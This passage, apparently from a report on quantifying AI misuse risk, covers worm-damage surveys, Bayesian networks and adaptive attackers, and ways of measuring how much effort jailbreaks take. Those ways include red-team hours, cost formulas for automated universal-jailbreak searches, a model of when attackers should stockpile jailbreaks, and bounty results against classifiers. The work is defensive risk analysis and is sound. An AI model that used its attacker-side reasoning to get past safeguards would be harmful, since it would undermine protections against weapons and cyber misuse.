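*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) studies programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer and destroy data. Since 2009, two such worms have each done at least $1 billion of damage, WannaCry (about $1 billion) and NotPetya (about $10 billion), both in 2017. This short record suggests about a 13% chance each year of a worm that damaging, and an expected loss on the order of $1 billion a year.

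To estimate how AI might change this, Halstead and Righetti divided attackers into five classes based on RAND's tiers. For each class they multiplied the chance that its members could launch a worm by the chance that at least one of them would want to. If the result for class i is p_i, the yearly chance of an attack from any class is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

They multiplied this by the likely damage to get the expected loss from the first major attack.

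They made their own estimates and, with the Forecasting Research Institute, ran a small survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments). Of the 33 people invited, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts answered in the summer of 2025, and 13 superforecasters and 4 experts answered a second round that winter. The table shows the median estimates of willingness, the chance that at least one member of a class would launch a worm within a year if it could.

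| Highest tier the attacker can reach | Estimated number of attackers | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, hobbyists | About 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| OC2, individual professionals | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| OC3, teams of ten | 100–1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| OC4, some leading cyber states | 10–50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| OC5, the most capable states | About 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

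Halstead and Righetti also express their own estimates as return periods. For example, they expect a willing OC3 attacker once every 20 to 50 years and a willing OC5 attacker once every 20 to 100 years.

The first round also asked respondents to suppose that AI had advanced enough for a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to use it to develop, within three months, the most powerful kind of exploit, code that takes over widely used software without any action by the victim. They were also to assume that the model had no safeguards and that anyone could download it. Under these assumptions, the median expert put the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, about 3.5 times the estimate without the advance. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, a threefold increase. The median expert's estimate of expected damage from all such worms that year rose from $15 billion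 to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's rose from $10 billion to $33 billion.

These numbers are fragile. The experts were people who happened to be available, some had commented on drafts of the report, and only four of them estimated willingness. Halstead and Righetti treat the results as guides to the order of magnitude. Comparing the results with a historical record of just two events was enough for them to reject part of the results as implausible. Even without the advance in AI, respondents expected at least ten times as much damage per year as that record suggests.

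Similar totals can also hide disagreement about who the attackers are. Halstead and Righetti expect a willing team of ten about once in 25 years, while the median superforecaster expects one nearly every year. A company deciding whether to defend itself against criminal gangs would get opposite answers from the two estimates. The disagreement is at least visible, and it shows that the next question to investigate is how often such teams appear.

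The survey covers how many attackers there are and whether they would act, but not how many hours they would spend trying to get past a safeguard, which a safeguard test also needs. It also combines the number of attackers in a class and the willingness of each one into a single figure, and Halstead and Righetti now think it would have been better to estimate the number separately.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does treat these quantities separately. Its nine models divide cyberattacks into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. The paper then combines the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain quantity from its plausible range and records how widely the results vary. Halstead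 and Righetti used the same technique, and their 90% intervals for expected damage spanned a factor of ten to a hundred.

### Bayesian networks

A one-off survey goes out of date as evidence arrives. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability of an intolerable outcome and to update that estimate with new evidence. They object that AI companies' risk thresholds mostly work as yes-or-no cut-offs, treating a model as safe until it reaches some level of ability and as dangerous afterwards.

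A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows showing which ones affect which. Each node has a set of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. When someone learns the value of one node, a computer can update the probabilities of all the others.

A hypothetical network has two nodes. The first is how much interest attackers have in a model, which experts give an 80% chance of being low and a 20% chance of being high. The second is how many serious attempts the developer detects in a year, which averages one if interest is low and ten if interest is high. If the developer detects five attempts, a result about 12 times more likely under high interest than low, the probability of high interest rises from 20% to 76%. The expected number of detected attempts next year rises from 2.8 to 7.8.

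The network can use experts' guesses where data is missing. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating each guess as a number of observations that depends on how confident the expert is. Suppose an expert thinks that 10% of attempts last more than 100 hours, and this guess counts as 20 observations, 2 of them over 100 hours. If the developer then measures 80 attempts and 20 last that long, the combined estimate is (2 + 20)/(20 + 80), or 22%. The guess affects the estimate less as the developer collects more data.

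Analysts already use such networks in other fields where data are scarce, including ship collisions and chain reactions of accidents in chemical plants. The work on AI is at an early stage. Jackson and colleagues include a network for phishing, the use of deceptive emails to trick people into giving up information. It links factors such as an AI's command of language and the quality of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious message. But the network only illustrates the structure, and they say no standard method yet exists for turning AI evaluation results into probabilities. They also warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats, since doing so can increase demand for security products, and that someone has to keep revising the network as attacks change.

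A network can't settle a disagreement that the evidence leaves open. If one expert thinks criminal teams are willing to attack once in 25 years and another thinks once a year, the result depends on how much weight each expert gets. The network makes that weight explicit and can show whether the disagreement changes the decision.

### Every choice of attacker implies a frequency

The best argument for choosing attackers by probability is that a developer has to accept some frequency of attacks stronger than those it tests against, whether or not it states the number. Suppose the developer in the worked example hires a red team that gives up after 80 hours (two working weeks). On the middle curve, about nine attempts a year last longer than that. Whoever approves the test has accepted those attempts, even if nobody has calculated how many there are.

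The same is true of the other two proposals. A company that protects its weights at SL3 has accepted the risk from OC4 operations, presumably because it thinks they are rare or too expensive to stop. Researchers who look for the strongest possible attacker still stop at some budget, such as 800 queries, and some real attackers will go further. How often stronger attackers appear stops mattering only when a defence has a margin as large as a good cipher's.

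Even the number of defences a system needs depends on how many attacks it faces. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the chance that at least one of N attempts gets past all of n defences as

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

where p is the chance that any one defence fails. If p is 10%, three defences leave about a 1% chance of a breach in ten attempts but a 63% chance in 1,000. Two more defences would bring the second figure back to 1%, provided that the defences fail independently. An auditor who knows only that a company has three defences can't tell whether that is enough.

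A stated frequency also gives a regulator a reason to choose one class of attacker over another, which RAND's tiers alone don't provide. It can expose inconsistencies too, as the 1980 calculations did for buildings under earthquake and snow loads. A similar calculation might show that a developer tolerates far more risk from one kind of misuse than from another.

One obvious objection is that people may give too much weight to a numerical estimate. Halstead and Righetti accept this, but answer that the main alternative, qualitative judgement, has biases of its own, and that a number makes it easier to find out why two people disagree. That is a good reason to prefer a number to just calling an attack "unlikely", but it doesn't help a developer who can't tell whether the 100-year attacker has 7,400 hours or 200,000.

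The choice of exponent matters more for longer return periods. In the worked example, changing it from −1.5 to −1 multiplies the one-year attacker's hours by about 6, the 100-year attacker's by 27 and the 1,000-year attacker's by almost 60. The method is therefore most useful for frequent misuse with limited harm, where a developer sees many attempts and can tolerate an occasional success, provided attackers don't adapt so quickly that last year's record is a poor guide. It is least useful for theft by the most capable states, because there are only about five of them, the harm from one success would be permanent, and estimates of their willingness to attack can differ as widely as the 3% and 35% in the worm study.

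## Where intelligent attackers differ from storms and earthquakes

Unlike a storm, an attacker can study a target before choosing how to attack it, learn from other people's attempts and wait for a better moment. Each of these abilities undermines an assumption that engineers make when they draw an exceedance curve. A developer can often fix the method, but only by making a more cautious assumption or by getting information about attackers that is hard to obtain.

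### Searching for the weakest point

Suppose there are 100 independent routes past a model's safeguards, and each has a 1% chance of being open. A random load arrives by one route and gets through 1% of the time. An attacker who tries all 100 has a 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, chance of finding at least one open. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer would have to cut each route's chance of being open to about 1 in 10,000.

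Engineers face a version of this problem with a chain under tension, which breaks at its weakest link and has the same formula for its chance of failure. A developer can likewise define the strength of its safeguards as the effort needed to find and use the easiest way past them. Adaptive red teams try to measure that effort.

But nobody has a full list of the routes past a language model's safeguards, whereas an engineer can count the links in a chain. If testers check 50 of the 100 routes and the developer closes any that are open, an attacker who tries the other 50 still has a 39% chance of getting in. The routes may also share weaknesses. If a single flaw opened all of them or none, the attacker's chance would stay at 1% however many routes they tried. Real systems presumably fall between these cases, so the failure rate of a typical route is a poor guide to the chance that a determined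 attacker gets in.

### Responding to the defence

The engineers' formula for reliability treats the load on a beam as independent of the beam's strength. That assumption fails when attackers respond to a safeguard. Suppose 100 people a year try to misuse a model. Eighty use route A, where 5% succeed, and 20 use route B, where 4% succeed, so the developer expects 4.8 successes a year. The developer then strengthens route A until only 0.5% succeed. If everyone keeps using the same route, there will be 1.2 successes. If the 80 people on route A switch to route B, there will be 4, and if they give up, there will be 0.8.

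An analysis based on last year's attempts would predict 1.2 in all three cases. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes both errors. Analysts who ignore attackers' ability to switch targets or methods tend to overstate what a defence achieves, and those who ignore deterrence tend to understate it.

A developer that can't predict how attackers will respond can assume the worst case, which here is that all 100 people take whichever route is now easiest. The estimate is then 4 successes, and more work on route A would be wasted until the developer has strengthened route B.

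Attackers may even respond to the risk analysis itself. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a defender whose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they are probably too hard, so only the third can happen, whatever order the experts chose. Another attacker might trust the defender's judgement and attempt whatever the analysis rates as most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking would come true, even a random one.

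This is a reason to keep some estimates secret, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with the details of its design basis threat. Secrecy helps less against an attacker who can infer the defender's priorities by looking at the defences.

The success rates of different steps in an attack can also depend on one another. If an attack has two steps that each succeed half the time, the whole attack succeeds 25% of the time when the steps are independent, but 50% of the time when the same half of the attackers succeed at both. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* recognises that how well an attacker prepares can affect later steps, but leaves such dependencies to future work.

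Testers can reproduce some of these responses by letting the attacker learn about the defence, but they have to do it for every defence they compare. *RATION* (2026), which proposes an access-control system for AI agents, tested that system against attackers who had a description of it and got feedback from repeated runs, but tested rival defences against attacks not tailored to them. The paper acknowledges that the rivals' results may understate how vulnerable they are. Without that caveat, a reader could conclude that a rival was the strongest defence when the attacks had not been adapted to it.

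### Sharing what they find

Unlike storms, attackers can combine their efforts. If 500 people each spend 20 hours looking for a jailbreak, they search for 10,000 hours in total, and if one of them publishes a working method, the other 499 can use it. That total exceeds the 7,400 hours spent by the 100-year attacker in the worked example with an exponent of −1.5. But each person spends only 20 hours, so a developer who looked at them one at a time would see nothing unusual.

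On the same curve, an ordinary year has 200 attempts lasting at least ten hours, averaging 30 hours each, for a total of 6,000 hours. If these attackers shared everything and never repeated one another's work, their combined effort would be close to that of a 100-year attacker every year.

Real groups are less efficient, since people who don't coordinate often try the same things. Publishing a jailbreak also alerts the developer, who can repair the safeguard before many people have used the method. The outcome then depends on whether the jailbreak spreads faster than the developer can respond. The developer loses these advantages if the group shares its results privately, or if it has stolen the weights and is attacking a copy that the developer can't repair.

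A developer could allow for sharing among attackers by counting a group as one attacker with 10,000 hours instead of 500 attackers with 20 hours each. It would need to know how large such groups are and how well they cooperate, which it may not be able to learn from records of individual accounts.

### Waiting for a better model

An attacker who finds a strong jailbreak may do better to save it. Using it risks exposing it, and a later model may be able to do more. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay on attackers' timing, gives a simple model of the choice. It assumes that the chance that a jailbreak still works halves every h months, and that its value rises by the same amount each time model capabilities double, which takes τ months. If the jailbreak is worth 1 unit today, its expected value after a wait of Δ months is

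U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, the AI evaluator METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete. The table shows the results for different half-lives.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Expected value compared with using it now |
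|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 |

If attackers hold back their strongest attacks, a developer has seen only the attacks that people were willing to reveal. A short weather record can also lack a severe storm, but only by chance. The withheld attacks are the ones that determine the tail of an exceedance curve.

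The essay offers no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks, but says it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are. It notes that the model also depends on developers improving their safeguards when they discover an attack. If they don't, an attacker loses little by using a jailbreak now, because it can be used again later. An attacker who needs money this month also has less reason to wait.

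Developers should be able to shorten the half-life by changing safeguards often and paying people to report weaknesses. In this model, waiting stops being worthwhile for attackers once the half-life falls below τ ln 2, or about three months. Some attacks might then come sooner, but they would target a less capable AI system, and the developer could learn from them.

Waiting also links how often attackers act to how likely they are to succeed. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only on days when the chance of success is above some level. A patient attacker sets that level high, so it attacks rarely but usually succeeds, while an impatient one attacks often and usually fails. A developer who combined the patient attacker's success rate with the impatient attacker's frequency would overestimate the risk, and the reverse combination would underestimate it.

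### The dispute over terrorism risk after 2001

Risk analysts had argued about most of these problems long before anyone worried about jailbreaks. After the attacks of September 2001, the new Department of Homeland Security had to decide which targets to protect and from what. Several of its methods used the formula

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage it does. Clymer and colleagues use a similar three-part formula for yearly harm, but they replace the probability of an attack with the number of attempts.

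Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that multiplying the three factors ignores correlations between them. He also argued that a defender can't use the formula to decide how best to divide a budget, and that estimates of an intelligent opponent's actions are ambiguous unless the analyst models how that opponent pursues its goals.

The same year, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised the department's first assessment of biological terrorism for mathematical mistakes, models more detailed than the data could support, and its treatment of terrorists' behaviour. Parnell, Borio and three colleagues, all members of the council's committee, explained the last problem in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). Experts had assigned probabilities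 to terrorists' choices, such as the choice of target, as they would to an earthquake or an equipment failure.

Terrorists pick the option that suits them best, so the real probabilities may be concentrated on a few scenarios that experts failed to single out. This is a better objection to multiplying experts' probability estimates than the one Parnell and colleagues made. They argued that the method would have made the risk of the 2001 attacks look insignificant, because experts would have given a small probability to the choice of the World Trade Center and another to the use of aircraft as weapons. But any fully specified scenario is improbable, including the one that eventually happens, and a risk assessment has to add up all of them.

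The council's broader 2010 review of the department's work found that the department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes were near the state of the art. Analysts had used the product formula for floods on the Thames as early as the nineteenth century. The council concluded that the formula was inadequate for terrorism, because a change in any of the three factors feeds back into the others. It also quoted a 1976 warning by Norman Rasmussen, a pioneer of probabilistic analysis for nuclear reactors, that his assumption of random failures was "surely not valid" for deliberate acts.

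*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defended the use of probabilities. It argued that intelligence agencies already make judgements about attackers, and that expressing those judgements in words hides how much people disagree. In 1951 American analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department had understood the odds to be much lower. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 80–20 in favour to 80–20 against.

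Ezell and colleagues accepted that attackers adapt. They proposed estimating probabilities based on current defences and current intelligence about terrorists, then estimating them again after each new defence. They saw no fundamental difference between this and estimating probabilities for a natural hazard. But because a defender rarely knows whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, they recommended showing decision-makers both the old and new estimates.

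Brown, who had sat on the 2008 committee, and Cox answered that re-estimating doesn't help if the attacker knows something the analyst doesn't. They made up this record of past attacks, in which each cell gives successes out of attempts.

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Less skilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

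Attack B works about twice as often as attack A for both groups, but it looks weak in the bottom row because mostly unskilled people have used it. A defender who can see only that row will think A is four times as dangerous and strengthen the defences against it. If everyone responded by switching to B, and each group kept its success rate with B, the overall share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%.

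An AI developer could make this mistake with its logs, since they record which methods got through but not how skilled each user was. Testing novices and experts separately can reduce the problem, but the developer still can't see what a particular attacker has discovered. Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't do so when the terrorists know more than they do.

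Brown and Cox also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research to claim that experts predict political and military events slightly worse than random guessing. That is a weaker argument against forecasting in general, because superforecasters have a good record. But even a superforecaster can't use information that only the attacker has.

Ezell and colleagues make a good case for stating beliefs about attackers as numbers, but Brown and Cox show that a defender who uses only those numbers to decide what to protect can go wrong. The department made a small concession to the second point by cutting the weight given to threat in some of its grants from 0.20 to 0.10, so that the priorities would depend less on assumptions about attackers.

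### A small game between defender and attacker

Game theory studies decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. In security, game theorists calculate what the attacker would do, whereas Ezell and colleagues would ask experts for a probability. Cox recommends a two-level calculation in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence for which that response does the least harm.

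Brown and Cox use an example to show why the attacker's information matters. An attacker can carry out one of two plans, such as attacks on two different port cities. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended city kills a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 in either city.

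The first two columns of the table follow Brown and Cox's assumptions. In the first, the attacker knows only the two probabilities and so chooses B. In the second, the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and tries A if it wouldn't. The third column adds an attacker who can see the defences and picks the plan that kills the most people on average.

| Defence | Expected deaths: attacker knows only the odds | Attacker can research B | Attacker can see the defences |
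|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 600,000 |
| Protect B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 300,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 120,000 |

A defender using a conventional analysis would expect an attack on B and protect only B. Protecting only B is right in the first column, but the defender should protect both targets in the other two. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect can compare the worst result in each row, which is 144,000 expected deaths for protecting both lightly and 300,000 for protecting only B. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of robust choice when a defender can't settle on one set of probabilities.

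Unpredictability can also help the defender. Suppose the attacker in the third column knows the defender's general policy but not what the defender will do on a given day. If the defender protects both cities on a randomly chosen 80% of days and only B on the rest, expected deaths fall to 108,000 whichever plan the attacker picks. Police at Los Angeles airport have used software to randomise their patrols for the same reason. An AI developer could likewise vary which accounts it selects for close review.

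In Brown and Cox's example, the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72% when the attacker can research both plans. The attacker sometimes finds that neither plan would work and stays at home, so the chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but every attack then succeeds. The fall in attacks leads Brown and Cox to suggest, mistakenly, that the defender faces the lowest risk in this case. Such research matters for AI because an attacker can often test a jailbreak with little effort before using it for anything harmful.

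Game theory requires the defender to know what the attacker wants and which options are available, and many games also assume that each side knows how the other sees the situation. Adversarial risk analysis, which combines game theory with ordinary risk analysis, drops that last assumption, according to *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*. The defender instead puts probabilities on what the attacker wants and believes. In 2010 the National Research Council judged that fully game-theoretic methods were not yet ready for problems of realistic complexity. An AI developer also can't list every attack, so a game can help it divide effort among known routes but can't account for a route that nobody has thought of.

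### How structural engineers treat deliberate attack

Structural engineers use a different method for bombs than for wind. To design a building that may be a target, they usually start from a specified quantity of explosive at a specified distance. Security specialists choose both figures, and the engineer then calculates the pressure on the walls and columns. This is the second of the three proposals, testing against a named attacker, although structural engineers use the third for almost everything else.

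Engineers also design buildings to survive damage whatever its cause. In 1968 a gas explosion on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in London, blew out a wall panel that supported the floors above. According to Liu (2025), in *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events*, the roof fell and set off a chain reaction that brought floors down almost to the ground. Engineers call this progressive collapse. Liu notes that design codes changed as a result.

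To check for it, an engineer can delete one column from a computer model of the building and see whether the rest of the structure can carry the load, then repeat the exercise for other columns. The chance of collapse from a hazard is

P(hazard) × P(local damage | hazard) × P(collapse | local damage)

where the vertical bar means "given". The column test reduces the last factor, so it is useful even if nobody can estimate the first. It works equally well for a bomb, a gas explosion or a lorry that hits the building.

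The collapse of the World Trade Center shows the limits of this kind of redundancy. After the aircraft hit, the towers stood for a time because the remaining structure took over the load, but fire then weakened it until it failed. Liu adds that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now requires designers of new nuclear plants to consider the impact of a large commercial aircraft, though it doesn't require operators to stop one.

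A developer can test its safeguards in a similar way. It could switch off a classifier and check whether account monitoring still catches misuse before it does much harm, or give testers an employee's password and see whether they can reach the weights. The limit on outgoing data in the draft SL5 standard works on the same principle.

This approach still requires an assumption about how strong the attacker is. An engineer who removes one column assumes that the attacker can't destroy three, and a developer who disables one safeguard makes the same kind of assumption. Accidents rarely destroy several well-separated columns at once, but an attacker might do so on purpose. Similarly, a jailbreak that gets past one classifier may get past another trained on similar data.

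### Managing risk without attack probabilities

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) argues that adaptive attackers and new technology make probabilistic analysis impractical for systems built on language models. It proposes more than 100 strategies that don't require probabilities, drawn from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields.

The strategies fall into five groups. The first changes a system's structure, for example by adding layers of defence or barriers that stop damage from spreading. The second detects attacks and responds to them. The third uses formal procedures, such as checklists and fault trees, to find weaknesses. The fourth is specifically for adaptive opponents and includes deception and game theory. The fifth covers long-term planning, such as releasing a product in stages. A company chooses among them by considering how much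 is at stake, its resources and whether it faces deliberate attack.

There is little evidence that this works for AI security. In an earlier study, which didn't look at attackers, reviewers considered the catalogue for a system prone to making things up. They judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, which had already used or considered another 31%. Gutfraind and Bier also warn that overlapping protections add cost and can introduce failures of their own, as happened in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

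A developer can use the strategies to decide what kinds of protection to add, but most of them don't show how many are enough, which still depends on how often people attack. Gutfraind and Bier think non-probabilistic methods best suit new applications with little data, and they expect a shift towards probabilities as data accumulates.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five older industries: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five set fixed requirements for certain unacceptable events and assess other risks probabilistically. The paper recommends the same combination for AI.

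A developer might, for example, require that no single employee can ever copy the weights, and separately estimate how many novices will get past its classifiers each year. The requirement doesn't depend on how often employees turn against the company. Touzet and colleagues point out that fixed guarantees are hard to give for current AI models because developers can't fully explain how they work, and they call for research into provably safe models. Fixed requirements should be easier to apply to theft than to misuse, since the locks, networks and access controls that protect the weights are ordinary engineering.

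### What survives of the analogy

The analogy with natural hazards holds best for decisions that don't depend on how attackers behave. A regulator can still set a tolerable rate of harm and demand more protection where a failure would be worse, as building codes do for hospitals. It can also keep separate estimates of how strong attacks are and how well the safeguards resist them, provided that someone revises the attack estimate whenever the safeguard estimate changes.

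The exceedance curve is less reliable for attackers than for storms. Engineers can use extreme-value statistics to extrapolate from a wind record because rare gusts come from the same kinds of weather as common ones. Pooled searches and stockpiled jailbreaks may have little to do with the everyday attempts in a developer's logs, and no formula fitted to those attempts can predict them. This problem is smaller when many unskilled people act separately, because one person's change of plans has little effect on the total.

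A state that wants to steal a model's weights can study the defences for years, so an average over past attempts does little to predict what the state will do. A developer will learn more by working out the state's best response to each defence and by checking what happens when a protection fails.

Natural hazards don't always fit the method either. The wave that flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 was about 14 metres high, while the plant's defences allowed for 5.7. Liu reports that tsunamis recorded in the area between 1704 and 1933 averaged 22.8 metres. The National Research Council gives the example of an earthquake that breaches the levees east of San Francisco and cuts off much of southern California's water. It considers this scenario as hard to analyse as terrorism because nothing like it has happened before. So hazards without intelligence can still be hard to forecast, but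 engineers who strengthen a sea wall don't have to worry that the next tsunami will change course to avoid it.

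## Whether attacker effort can be measured

A developer that tests against a named class of attacker, or chooses an attacker by probability, needs to know how much effort its safeguards can withstand. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder discussed the effort needed to get past a protection, which they called the "work factor", a term from physical security. A designer can compare it with the attacker's resources.

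The effort needed to guess a password is easy to calculate. There are 26^4, or 456,976, four-letter passwords. Someone typing a guess every ten seconds would need 53 days to try them all, while a computer making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second.

Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that designers could estimate the effort needed to break many computer protections. An attacker often can't succeed by trying every possibility and has to look for a mistake in the system's implementation. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long such a search would take. Looking for a jailbreak is a search of this kind.

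Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, applied the idea to machine learning after studying systems with millions of users. They found that even attackers who knew every component seldom succeeded at the first attempt. They therefore suggested that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs, so that each further attempt would take more effort. Since then, researchers have tried to measure attacker effort directly, in hours, dollars and prize money.

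### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how the Institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading AI systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. They expect a novice would take far longer than seven hours.

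The two times cover different kinds of work. For the earlier system, the testers found and applied an already public vulnerability, so the 10 minutes exclude the time its discoverer spent. For the later system, they had to develop a new jailbreak. If someone published that jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only minutes, at least until the developer fixed the weakness.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". Among recent models from different companies, attack times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. On one model, the team took about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A single attack time therefore can't describe a model's resistance unless the developer also names the kind of misuse.

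Each of these times also comes from one team, and luck affects how soon a team finds a jailbreak. If a team finds jailbreaks at random but at a steady average rate, a single search that took seven hours is compatible with an average search time from two hours to more than 250. Several teams working separately would narrow that range, but expert time is expensive.

### The price of an automated search

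Timm and colleagues, from the research non-profit FAR.AI, measured effort in dollars. They divided the cost of attacking each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Their random attacks cost $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in the same way would cost more than $14,200.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first:

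cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

The attacker in this calculation tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than four. The remaining candidates are tested on about 100 requests in total, to confirm that they are reliable. The first jailbreak costs about $50 if each attempt costs 5 cents, each candidate takes 20 attempts on average, and one candidate in 50 works. Timm and colleagues raise the estimate if many of the successful candidates are near-copies of one another, because the attacker then has to find one idea rather than any of many.

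The table compares the results. The last two rows give the median of five fields of misuse.

| Measure of cost | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average per jailbreak found | $58 | $278 |
| First jailbreak, with quick screening | $164 | $393 |
| First jailbreak, without screening | $925 | $3,300 |

Grok 4.5 is the cheaper model to break in every row, but the price for either model varies more than tenfold across the rows. The ranking of fields also changes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok's weakest field was cyber misuse, at $24 per jailbreak. But when Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of the first jailbreak with screening, cyber misuse was the most expensive of the four fields in which they had found jailbreaks, at $206.

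The gap between the weakest and strongest models also depends on the measure used. The $14,200 limit is about 245 times $58, but the two figures come from different formulas. The limit comes from the formula for the first jailbreak, which gives $164 for Grok, and it is only 87 times that amount. These figures support the ranking of the models much better than they support any particular price.

All of these prices cover only the use of the models by someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They don't include the testers' wages or the work of building the toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore warns that the dollar figures show how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices.

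### Bounties and contests

Developers can also offer a prize and see whether anyone wins it. Anthropic offered top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000 for breaking the classifiers described by Cunningham and colleagues. The table lists four versions of the classifiers, from oldest to newest. A vulnerability counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

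| Safeguard | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Time the finders reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 27 hours on average for the four that answered all eight questions |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 33 hours on average |
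| Newest system | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 30 hours |

The times in the last column leave out the testers who failed. One tester reported spending 30 hours on the only serious vulnerability in the newest system, but all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours. Attackers can't know in advance whether they will be the one who succeeds, so the total is a better guide to how long an average search takes.

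The improvement from one version to the next is less certain than it looks in the table. If the newest system were no stronger than the oldest, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries. For the last two versions, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. Most of these changes should have helped or motivated the testers, so the newer systems may be stronger than they look in this comparison.

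An unclaimed prize shows that participants didn't find a winning attack with the effort they thought the prize was worth. For example, a tester who values an hour at $100 and expects a 10% chance of winning $35,000 can justify about 35 hours of work. A terrorist group or an intelligence service may be willing to put in far more effort, so a bounty provides little evidence of what such attackers would find.

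A bounty's conditions matter as much as its amount. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a bounty that OpenAI announced in April 2026, which offered $25,000 to the first person who could use a single prompt to get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions. It covered only Codex Desktop, applicants needed relevant experience, and the prompt had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation.

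A contest can test many models against the same attackers. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company relaunched its public contest in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. Using data from an earlier contest with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute found that models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model takes more effort to break.

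### What a failed search shows

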